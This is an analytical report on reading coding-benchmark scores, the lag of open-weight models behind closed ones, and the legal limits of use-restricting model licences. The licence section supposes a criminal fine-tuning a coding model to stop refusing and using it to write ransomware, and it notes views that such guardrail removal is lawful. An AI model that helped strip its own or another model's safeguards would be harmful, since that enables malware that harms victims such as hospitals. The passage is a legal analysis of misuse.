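North Mini Code scored 67.6% on SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent harness and 61.0% in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler harness, according to Cohere Labs' model card, *North-Mini-Code-1.0*. SWE-agent gives the model special commands for editing files, while mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line. Cohere had also trained the model on far more examples from SWE-agent than from mini-SWE-agent.

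The harness may not explain the whole 6.6-point gap. Cohere mentions the 61.0% score when describing a training stage that came before a final round of reinforcement learning, which added 3.0 points. If the 61.0% score dates from that stage, the harness accounts for about 3.6 points of the gap.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re measured a much larger effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Moving an OpenAI model from Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to the benchmark's Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap. The model could do the work in either harness but was more likely to run out of time in Terminus 2.

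Testers can run every model in the same harness, as SWE-bench's maintainers did with the current models in February 2026. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed the maintainers' tests because most published scores come from the labs. A shared harness makes scores easier to compare but puts models trained for other tools at a disadvantage. If each developer uses its best harness instead, the scores are closer to what customers could get, but differences between them no longer reflect the models alone. *GLM-5.1*, a model card from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives both kinds of score for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model scored 63.5% in Terminus 2 and 69.0% in Claude Code.

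Spending limits can change the ranking too. In Deng and colleagues' main results, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and GPT-5 resolved 41.8%. When the researchers capped each attempt at $2, Sonnet 4 fell to 17.6% and GPT-5 to 25.9%.

The cost limit also makes another of their results hard to interpret. Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% on the public tasks and only 9.1% on the private start-up code. Contamination could have inflated the public score, but if the private test had the $2 limit, the right comparison is with 17.6%, which removes three-quarters of the gap. The rest may be because the private code is harder to work on.

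Higher reasoning settings let a model generate more text before it answers. On SWE-rebench, another coding leaderboard, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b resolved nearly twice as many tasks in its high-effort mode as in its standard one. Anyone who runs it with the default setting will get much weaker performance than its high-effort score suggests.

Terminal-Bench now gives every task in version 4.0 an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. This removes most failures from running out of time, but it can hide differences in how many tokens models use. In the leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

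### The number of attempts

Most tables report pass@1, the chance of solving a task in one attempt, averaged over all tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, testers run each task n times, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. For each task:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices in which every attempt failed. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

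Cohere reports that North Mini Code scores 61.0% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 80.2% with ten. These figures come from different set-ups, so the 19-point gap can't be attributed to the extra attempts alone. The 80.2% is for a version from before reinforcement learning, and the 61.0% comes from mini-SWE-agent, which Cohere didn't use for its main results. The published score of 67.6% includes 3.0 points from reinforcement learning, which suggests that the earlier version scored about 64.6% on one attempt in SWE-agent. If the ten-attempt test used SWE-agent too, the extra attempts added about 16 points.

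If the model had a 64.6% chance of solving each task, it would solve practically all of them within ten attempts. It solves only 80.2%, which shows that its chance of success varies a lot between tasks. It solves many tasks reliably and fails others even after ten attempts.

Pass@10 is useful to a developer planning more training, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. It is less useful to a programmer with a new bug, who doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests and would have to write tests or read up to ten patches to find one that works. Cohere's 67.6% is averaged over three runs but is still pass@1, because a task solved in only one run counts as a third of a success.

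### What developers choose to report

Developers decide which tests to publish, which competing models to include and which results to mention first. In its announcement, Cohere wrote that North Mini Code outperformed Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on an index of coding tests. Raschka, who writes about language-model design, points out that the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leads on all four agentic tests in Cohere's own table. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 49.5% on SWE-bench Pro, where North Mini Code scored 40.2%. Cohere included these results in the table but did not mention them in the text.

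Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.1. In the model card's introduction, it calls GLM-5.1's result on SWE-bench Pro the best of any model, but on two other benchmarks it compares GLM-5.1 only with its own previous model. The card's table shows Claude Opus 4.6 ahead on both, by 49.8% to 42.7% on NL2Repo, which tests building a whole repository, and by 65.4% to 63.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same harness.

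With enough benchmarks, almost any good model can come first on something. If three equally capable models took ten independent tests, each would have a 98% chance of winning at least one by luck.

The columns of a score table often come from different sources. Cohere took rivals' scores from their developers or from the independent tester Artificial Analysis where it could, and ran the missing tests itself. The agentic scores for Google's Gemma 4 came from Alibaba's Qwen team, a competitor. Raschka warns that harness versions, prompts and time limits may therefore differ between columns, and gives more weight to Cohere's comparisons of its own model before and after reinforcement learning.

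### How much does a small lead prove?

Z.ai reports that GLM-5.1 scored 58.4% on SWE-bench Pro, ahead of GPT-5.4 at 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.3%. On the 731 public tasks, that is about five more tasks solved than GPT-5.4 and eight more than Claude.

The 731 tasks can be treated as a sample of all similar tasks, and a different sample would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.58 and n = 731, this is √(0.2436/731), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 3.6 points, so GLM-5.1's result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to 62%. For the difference between two such scores, treated as independent, the margin is about 5.1 points. The leads of 0.7 and 1.1 points are far smaller, so the scores don't establish a ranking.

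The real uncertainty is probably greater than the formula gives, because all 731 tasks come from 11 projects and tasks from the same project resemble each other. The margin of error also doesn't cover differences in harness or the 200 or more broken tasks.

When both models have attempted the same tasks, a paired comparison can be more precise. It uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. Suppose someone tests a model and a compressed copy of it on all 731 tasks, and the copy fails 40 that the original solved but solves 15 that the original failed. The copy's net loss is 25 tasks, or 3.4 points, which is within the 5.1-point margin for independent scores. The paired margin is roughly 1.96 × √(40 + 15)/731, or 2.0 points, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

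GLM-5.1's five-task lead over GPT-5.4 wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 95% level even in a paired comparison. At best, GLM-5.1 solved every task GPT-5.4 solved and five more. If the models were equally good, all five differences would still favour the same model about 6% of the time. GLM-5.1's eight-task lead over Claude could be significant, but only if the two models differed on no more than about a dozen tasks, which is unlikely for models from different companies.

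Published margins also need checking. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scores 87.4% with a margin of 1.8 points, but the formula above gives 6.9 points for a single run of 89 tasks. The published margin probably includes only how much the score varies when the model repeats the same tasks, not how much it would change with different tasks.

### What is different about open weights

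Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses the copy, the serving software and the settings, and may get worse results than the model card reports.

Compression is one possible reason that a copy of a model might not match its published score. GLM-5.1 has the same architecture as its predecessor GLM-5, which SemiAnalysis lists at 744 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each. Doubleword's *GLM-5.1* page offered an eight-bit version and repeated Z.ai's claim of 58.4% on SWE-bench Pro. Unsloth's *GLM-5.1* guide explains how to run a copy with fewer than three bits per weight, which would need roughly 250 gigabytes. Neither copy would necessarily match that score.

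The loss depends on how much the model is compressed. In 2024, Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and found almost no loss with an 8-bit floating-point format and a loss of 1% to 3% with 8-bit integers. Well-made 4-bit copies did nearly as well. Compression may affect coding agents more than these results suggest, because a small mistake early in a long session can spoil the work that follows.

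The same weights can score differently on different hosts. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics exam through a range of hosts. Several scored about 93%, but Amazon's version scored about 83% and Microsoft's 80%. Microsoft traced its result to older serving software that ignored the requested reasoning effort and used a lower setting. The gaps could be larger or smaller for coding. Moonshot has since published a tool for checking whether other hosts' copies of Kimi K2 make tool calls correctly, which matters more directly to coding agents.

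North Mini Code works best if the harness feeds its earlier reasoning back to it after each tool call, and the serving software needs a component from Cohere to separate that reasoning from the calls. If a host drops the reasoning, the model has to reconstruct its plan at each step. Customers would then get worse results and might attribute them to the weights rather than to the host's setup.

Independent tests of open-weight models can have the same problem. Deng and colleagues report running these models on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which usually have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, so it needs about a terabyte even at eight bits per parameter. The copy that scored 27.7% in their test was therefore probably compressed further, unless they ran it differently from the others.

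A model's score doesn't carry over to its derivatives. Fine-tuning can improve a model at one kind of programming and make it worse at others, and merging can damage abilities that both parents had. But model cards are easy to copy. VedaLabs' *Model Card for North Mini Code* repeats Cohere's description of tests that Cohere ran on its own files. Those tests are evidence about VedaLabs' copy only if the weights are identical.

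Open weights let anyone with enough hardware rerun a test on exactly the same model. Doubleword stopped serving GLM-5.1 in October 2026, but researchers can still download it and check Z.ai's result. With a closed model, they can do this only while the developer keeps that version available. A company choosing between hosts or compressed copies can also run each of them on the same few hundred tasks from its own private code, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training.

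### A checklist for score tables

- Check the benchmark's name, version and number of tasks, and whether anyone has since found it contaminated or faulty.
- Find out which harness each model used, and who ran the test.
- Look for the number of attempts. A pass@10 score isn't comparable with a pass@1 score.
- Compare the limits on time, tokens and cost, and the reasoning setting.
- Treat a lead as uncertain if it is within the margin for a difference between mid-range scores, which is about 5 points on 731 tasks, 6 on 500 and 15 on 89.
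- Read every row of the table, and look for recent rivals that the developer left out.
- Make sure the score belongs to the copy you plan to use, including its compression level and host.

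## How far behind closed models are open-weight coding models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models two to six months behind the best closed ones. The gap varies much more by type of work. Open-weight models have led at building web pages and come very close on command-line tasks, but they are far behind at writing changes that a project's maintainers would accept. The few comparisons between licences suggest that MIT-licensed models stay fairly close to those with custom licences, although the strongest open-weight coding model of autumn 2026 has a custom licence.

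### Points and months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. It reports the gap in points between two models' scores and the lag in months since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. In June 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, nine points below the closed Claude Fable 5. The closed GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's score 3.4 months earlier.

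The lag in time and the gap in points can move in opposite directions because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January, 52 in June and 62 in July. An open-weight model that scores 50 in June is five months and two points behind. If another scores 52 in July, the lag falls to one month but the gap grows to ten points. If nobody then releases a new model, the gap stays the same but the lag keeps growing.

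The gap in benchmark points is more useful to a developer choosing a model today, while the gap in months is more useful to a regulator who has seen a worrying ability in a closed model and wants to know when anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability.

Point gaps between models are comparable only within one version of an index. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In early December, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put its score at 46 to 47, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. The model hadn't changed, so the lower score almost certainly comes from a different version of the index. The wider gap could be due to harder tests, newer closed models or both.

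### Four estimates of the lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured this with its own index, the ECI, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model available was not significantly better.

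Epoch tests whether one model is significantly better than another by repeatedly drawing random samples from its benchmark results and recalculating every model's score. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of these samples. This rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

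Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, so on scores alone it was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty ranges of the two scores mostly overlap, so K2.6 could count as a match for Gemini 3 Pro under the 5% rule. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after K2.6 and scored 159.4, about eight points higher, which is the same as Epoch's average gap for the period.

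Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, using data from METR, which measures the "time horizon" of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Mozilla, the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as long. When the best closed model could manage 12 hours of work, the best open-weight one could manage about seven. The 12-hour figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so we can infer little from the estimate about models released since.

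Hugging Face's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), puts open-weight models two to five months behind closed ones. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), this range comes from a combined ranking called AI World and measures how long it took an open-weight model to reach a score similar to a closed model's.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, from 3 December. It puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's newer Ergo 177 days behind. Both gaps are measured on the Progress Index, which launched in late October, according to EconoTimes.

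| Source | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Average over every day from January to May 2026 |
| Mozilla | 4.4 months | Trends in the length of task models can complete |
| Hugging Face | 2 to 5 months | Scores in a combined ranking |
| Raschka | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro | How long one release took to reach an earlier closed score |

K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag doesn't show that the lag has fallen since Epoch's estimate, because Raschka measures each model's lag at release, while Epoch also counts the days until the next release. If a new leading open-weight model came out every two months, each 93 days behind at release, Epoch's method would give an average of roughly four months.

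These estimates all cover more than coding. METR's tasks are mostly software work, but the other indexes mix programming with subjects such as science and general knowledge.

### The gap by kind of coding work

Scores on individual benchmarks better reflect what a programmer would notice. Most of the Kimi K3 results in Mozilla's comparison come from Moonshot, apparently including those for Terminal-Bench 2.1 and FrontierSWE. OpenHands' *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap* reports SWE-bench Verified results from Vals AI, an independent testing company. The DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench-Science results come from Hugging Face's report.

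| Work | Best open-weight result listed | Closed model | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and interfaces (Frontend Code Arena) | Kimi K3, first place | Behind K3 | LMArena, from developers' votes |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Kimi K3, 88.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8% | Moonshot |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.7% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66.4% | Moonshot |
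| Fixing issues (SWE-bench Verified) | Kimi K3, 93.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 96.2% | Vals AI |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 69% | Leading model, 74% | Same harness for all models |
| Real engineering tickets (FrontierSWE) | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Claude Fable 5, 86.6 | Moonshot |
| Changes a maintainer would accept (FrontierCode 2.0) | Kimi K3, 17.7% | Claude Opus 5.5, 45.5% | Cognition |
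| Scientific tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 13% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Cited by Hugging Face |

Open-weight models do best when people judge a finished web page. In the Frontend Code Arena, where developers compare results without knowing which model made them, K3 led in six of seven categories. GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5 in a similar contest, Design Arena's test of building a web page from a single prompt, at less than a tenth of the price per output token. Voters in these contests see how a page looks and works but don't have to maintain its code.

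The near tie on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is weaker evidence than it looks. The half-point gap amounts to less than one of the test's 89 tasks, and Moonshot reports a score for K3 that is 3.3 points higher than the one in Meta's comparison.

DeepSWE is a fairer comparison because every model used the same harness. Claude Fable 5 scored 70%, one percentage point above GLM-5.3, but cost an average of $13.41 per task, compared with $3.99 for GLM-5.3. For the price of one attempt with Fable 5, a company could run GLM-5.3 three times and keep the best result, if it could reliably tell which was best.

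Models with similar scores can differ in speed. K3 averaged 619 seconds per task in Vals AI's tests, 3.4 times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol. A programmer would notice the extra wait more than the 2.8-point difference in score.

The largest gap in ordinary software work is on FrontierCode. Many of K3's solutions may work but still need rewriting before a maintainer would accept them. The gap is even larger on the scientific tasks, where most of the open-weight models tested scored below 10%. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is not the strongest open-weight model, so the 50-point difference probably overstates the best one's gap. On cybersecurity tasks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag than most general estimates, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the lag at four to seven months.

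### Independent results for the newest models

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the strongest independent results of the recent open-weight models. In October it scored higher on the Intelligence Index than Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it also overtook Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

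According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page, the index combined ten tests at that point. Only two, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode, are mainly about programming. Artificial Analysis measured K3.1 Pro at 67.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly above the 65.7% that Moonshot AI had reported. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 wrote in *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that this was the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded on that test. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete the index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, so its low price per token overstates how much a customer would save.

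Lambert places Meta's Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. It was the strongest American open-weight model in mid-October, about two months after GLM-5.3 came out. The additional safety training Meta gave it before release seems to have reduced its performance only slightly. Lambert thinks it is a version of the closed Muse Spark 1.2. If so, it lost only one point on the Intelligence Index.

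The French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October, before releasing the weights, and the model scored 38 on the same index at the time. At the end of the month, Mistral published updated weights for a model called Le Chonk. *Updated Le Chonk weights target private agentic coding* (O'Shei, 2026) reports Mistral's claim that the model leads other open-weight models on FrontierCode. The claim comes without a score, so it doesn't show how close Le Chonk is to the closed models.

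### Do permissively licensed models trail the others?

Moonshot wrote a separate licence for K3.1 Pro instead of using MIT or Apache 2.0. The model's Hugging Face page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the licence as "kimi-k3.1-pro". Developers who accept only standard permissive licences therefore can't use the open-weight model with the best coding results of the autumn.

Their closest alternative has often come from Z.ai, which released GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 under MIT. GLM-5.1 came out in April 2026, 13 days before Kimi K2.6, which has a modified MIT licence. Epoch scores GLM-5.1 at 149.9 and K2.6 at 151.6. Epoch's averages equate eight points with four months, so the 1.7-point difference is worth less than a month. It is also much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

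The gap was wider in July. Kimi K3 scored 93.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which has an MIT licence, scored 82.8%. Inkling, an Apache 2.0 model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, scored 77.6% in its developer's own test. A company that accepted only Apache 2.0 was therefore about 16 points behind Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, while one that also accepted MIT was about 11 points behind.

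Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, a month after Moonshot announced K3, and the two models tied on DeepSWE. If GLM-5.3 is under the same MIT licence as GLM-5.1, a permissively licensed model caught up with K3 on that test in about a month.

The licence is unlikely to cause these differences. K3 is almost three times as large as Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, and models with custom terms are usually their developer's largest. Muse Spark Open has restrictive terms and still trails GLM-5.3. Permissive terms are also common among fairly large models. Over 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences, according to 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), which cites an earlier Hugging Face report.

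The gap between open-weight and closed models is hard to measure with Epoch's data because its licence labels are inconsistent. Epoch labels Kimi K2.5 "unrestricted" and Kimi K2 Thinking "restricted use", although Moonshot released both under a modified MIT licence. It also labels Gemma 4 as restricted, although Google released it under Apache 2.0. Comparing average scores by label would put some models in the wrong group.

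### Is the gap closing?

Epoch AI's averages suggest that the gap widened slightly, from three months and seven points to four months and eight points in 2026. But the earlier lag is averaged over nearly three years and the later one over only five months, so a few strong closed releases could explain the change. Mozilla found a smaller gap of five points, but its figure is for a single day, 1 September, soon after the releases of K3 and GLM-5.3, when one would expect the gap to be near its smallest.

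In Mozilla's METR analysis, the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If these trends continued, open-weight models would gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) and close the gap of 0.8 of a doubling in about 11 months. This forecast is fragile because one unusually good closed model would change the closed trend, and Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's work.

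Some of the apparent progress comes from benchmarks that are nearly solved. K3's 93.4% on SWE-bench Verified is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.2%, but K3 failed 1.7 times as many of the 500 tasks (about 33, compared with about 19 for Sol). On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GLM-5.2 scored 62.1% and Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark suits the models of a particular period, and that using one fixed set to compare all models is a mistake. Good models eventually all get similar scores on an old test. However, a harder test doesn't always show a wider gap. K3.1 Pro was as close to the best closed models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as K3 had been on version 2.1.

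Public tests may also understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch suggests that open-weight developers may work harder to raise their scores on public benchmarks. If so, the lag on a company's private code could be longer than the headline estimates. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

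Estimates based on public models can understate how far open-weight models are behind the strongest existing model, because closed developers don't release everything they have. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. This matters little to programmers who can't use such models, but it matters more for forecasting risk, because the first model with a dangerous ability may exist for months before it appears in any public comparison.

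Open-weight developers may also depend on closed models for some of their progress. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. A developer that trains on another model's answers can catch up quickly, but it has to wait until that model is available, so this method alone would always leave some lag. It would also work less well if closed developers got better at blocking such accounts. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's gains to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, which doesn't necessarily require a closed model.

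That kind of training needs a lot of computing power. EconoTimes reported in late November that US limits on advanced AI computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Such delays would increase the lag even if the closed models stopped improving.

Nobody has good measurements for much of what programmers do, such as working out what a customer wants or keeping a large private codebase consistent over several months. FrontierCode is closer to that work than most benchmarks, and it shows one of the largest gaps between open-weight and closed models. This is a reason to doubt that open-weight models that nearly tie closed ones on command-line tasks would also do so on that work.

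## Can a licence prevent misuse?

A licence can discourage misuse by companies with lawyers and assets, but can do very little to stop a criminal who runs a model on a private machine. To enforce a use restriction, the developer has to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible, prove a legal right and obtain a remedy that the person cares about. There is no public record of a developer doing this in court for an open-weight model. A developer has far more control if it keeps the weights on its own servers, and no licence can restore that control once the weights are public.

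### How a use restriction is supposed to work

A use restriction makes permission to use a model depend on what the user does with it. If the licence forbids writing malware and someone uses the model to write ransomware, that person loses that permission. The developer can then sue, or ask a website that hosts the person's version of the model to remove it.

The best-known licences of this kind are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs. BigScience, an international research project, wrote one for its language model BLOOM in 2022 and then adapted it for other models. According to the preamble, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, the restrictions let the licensor enforce the licence against misuse. BigCode adapted the text again in May 2023 for its coding model StarCoder. That version forbids, for example, generating malware and failing to tell users that a machine produced the output, according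 to the OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*.

The restrictions are meant to carry over when someone shares or adapts the model. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* allows people to publish a derivative model under any licence that includes them. BigScience requires distributors to make the restrictions an "enforceable provision" of any agreement that covers the model. If a company fine-tunes a RAIL model and sells the result, its contract must repeat the restrictions, and so must the contract of any customer who resells the model.

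Meta lists its restrictions in a separate acceptable-use policy, but the Llama 3.2 licence requires users to follow that policy, so breaking the policy also breaks the licence. Under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 106 had an acceptable-use policy. For 89 of them, the policy was part of a custom licence, and the other 17 were Google's Gemma models.

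### gpt-oss and policies outside the licence

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the models are released under Apache 2.0 and a "gpt-oss usage policy". That *Usage Policy* is two sentences long. The first describes OpenAI's aims, and in the second users "agree to comply with all applicable law". The policy has no terms on malware or on what happens if someone breaks it. OpenAI's late-2025 policy for its hosted services is much more specific. It bans malicious cyber activity and unsolicited safety testing.

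It is unclear whether the gpt-oss policy limits the rights that Apache 2.0 grants. An OpenAI help page describes those rights as "subject to" the policy, which suggests that OpenAI offers gpt-oss under both sets of terms together. A copyright owner is free to do this.

Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 is incompatible with a usage policy of this kind. Section 2 grants broad rights whatever the user's purpose, and section 4's complete list of conditions for redistribution doesn't include following a usage policy. They also cite section 9 as showing that users needn't accept the licence. This seems to be a mistake, because that section covers warranties, and the section 9 that deals with acceptance is in version 3 of the GPL. Their argument still holds without this point, since nothing in Apache 2.0 requires users to accept extra terms.

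Their reading seems stronger. OpenAI created the ambiguity by announcing a standard licence and putting another term in a separate file, and courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them. The answer hardly matters for gpt-oss, because its users have to obey the law anyway. At most, OpenAI would gain a contract claim against someone who had used the model illegally.

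Whether a usage policy binds users would matter more for a policy that banned lawful uses. Alibaba published a usage policy for its Qwen models in 2025, but Chae and colleagues found no reference to it in the models' cards or licences. Someone who downloads a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 may never learn that the policy exists. US courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms available only through a link unless users had fair notice of them.

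Separate policies are also easy to remove. In *Delete USAGE_POLICY*, the Hugging Face user Kenan023214 deleted the gpt-oss policy file from a repository with a single edit, which Apache 2.0 doesn't forbid. If OpenAI had put the policy in a NOTICE file, redistributors would have had to keep it, but under Apache 2.0 the contents of a NOTICE file are for information only and don't modify the licence.

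### What enforcement would require

Suppose a criminal downloads a coding model whose licence bans malware, fine-tunes it to stop refusing requests and uses it to write ransomware. The developer has no record of the criminal's prompts, and a finished program doesn't usually show which model wrote it. The developer might learn that its model was used if investigators seized the criminal's computer, but by then the police would already have a case against the criminal.

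Misuse of image models can be easier to detect because some websites offer it openly. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney used California's unfair competition law to sue the operators of websites that made non-consensual intimate images with modified open models. Henderson and Lemley point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the developers of such models had not sued anyone over these uses, although almost all their licences prohibited them.

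Even if the developer knew about the ransomware, it would need the criminal's name and address to sue. Anyone can download an ungated model without giving either, and the criminal may have got the files from a mirror site. Ransomware groups work under false names, often in countries where a foreign company would struggle to bring a case.

The developer would then have to establish a legal right. Copyright may not protect weights, and even if it does, it may not support this claim. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a US appeals court considered the terms for World of Warcraft, which banned bots (programs that play the game automatically). The court decided that players who used bots broke their contract with the game's owner but did not infringe its copyright, because the ban had too little to do with copying or the other acts that copyright controls. A ban on writing malware has the same problem.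 The developer could reply that running a model copies its weights into memory, and that the licence permits this copying only for approved purposes. But the developer would still be objecting to the ransomware rather than to the copying.

A contract claim looks more promising, at least against someone who clicked "I agree" on an official download page such as Meta's.

But US copyright law can block, or "preempt", a contract claim that would create a private version of copyright. Appeals courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one court enforced a licence that restricted commercial use of a database of telephone listings, reasoning that a contract affects only the people who make it. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), another court rejected a website's claim that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its lyrics transcriptions, because the claim was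 really about copying. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on creating malicious code has a better chance than a ban on competing with the developer, since a court could see the ban on malicious code as protecting public safety.

Anti-hacking law is unlikely to help prevent misuse. The US Supreme Court decided in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't exceed their authorised access to a computer merely by misusing information they are allowed to reach. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to someone who removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. The developer has already given that person access to the entire model, so they aren't exceeding their authorised access. The US Copyright Office likewise took the view that bypassing a model's guardrails doesn't violate the law against breaking digital locks.

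Even if the developer won, it might not gain much. Contract damages compensate the person who brings the claim for their own loss. When ransomware shuts down a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the loss, and it has no contract with the criminal. A court could order the criminal to stop using the model, but the order wouldn't disable the criminal's copy, and someone who already risks prison for extortion is unlikely to obey.

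### Has anyone enforced one?

According to the 2025 journal version of *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, no developer had sought money or a court order for a breach of its AI terms. The only enforcement it mentions is that some accounts were suspended. No later lawsuit is publicly known, and in October 2026 Lambert described Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open as "unproven in court". Developers may have sent warning letters or settled disputes privately.

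The closest case involving open weights was a dispute over access. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone leaked the weights. Meta sent copyright complaints to get unofficial copies removed from sites such as GitHub, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the complaints.

OpenAI had an easier time in January 2024, when it banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a candidate for US president. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could close the account without going to court.

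Developers also have reasons to avoid testing their terms in court. Many trained their models on data from websites whose terms may have forbidden it, and they face lawsuits over this. Henderson and Lemley suggest that this would make them unsympathetic plaintiffs. A loss could set a precedent against every developer's terms, and a win could help website owners enforce their own terms against AI companies.

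### What restrictions can still achieve

Use restrictions affect organisations that are easy to find and have something to lose. A company may follow legally doubtful terms because a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. The Apache Software Foundation reviewed AI tools for its own projects in August 2026 and accepted several DeepSeek models with MIT-licensed weights. It prohibited DeepSeek-Coder and the original DeepSeek-V3, probably because DeepSeek had released both under its own licence with use restrictions.

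Commercial conditions also depend on users' caution. Mistral's licence for its coding model Devstral 2, quoted in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (Willison, 2026), gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Mistral can't see who runs the model, but a large company has good reason not to risk being caught.

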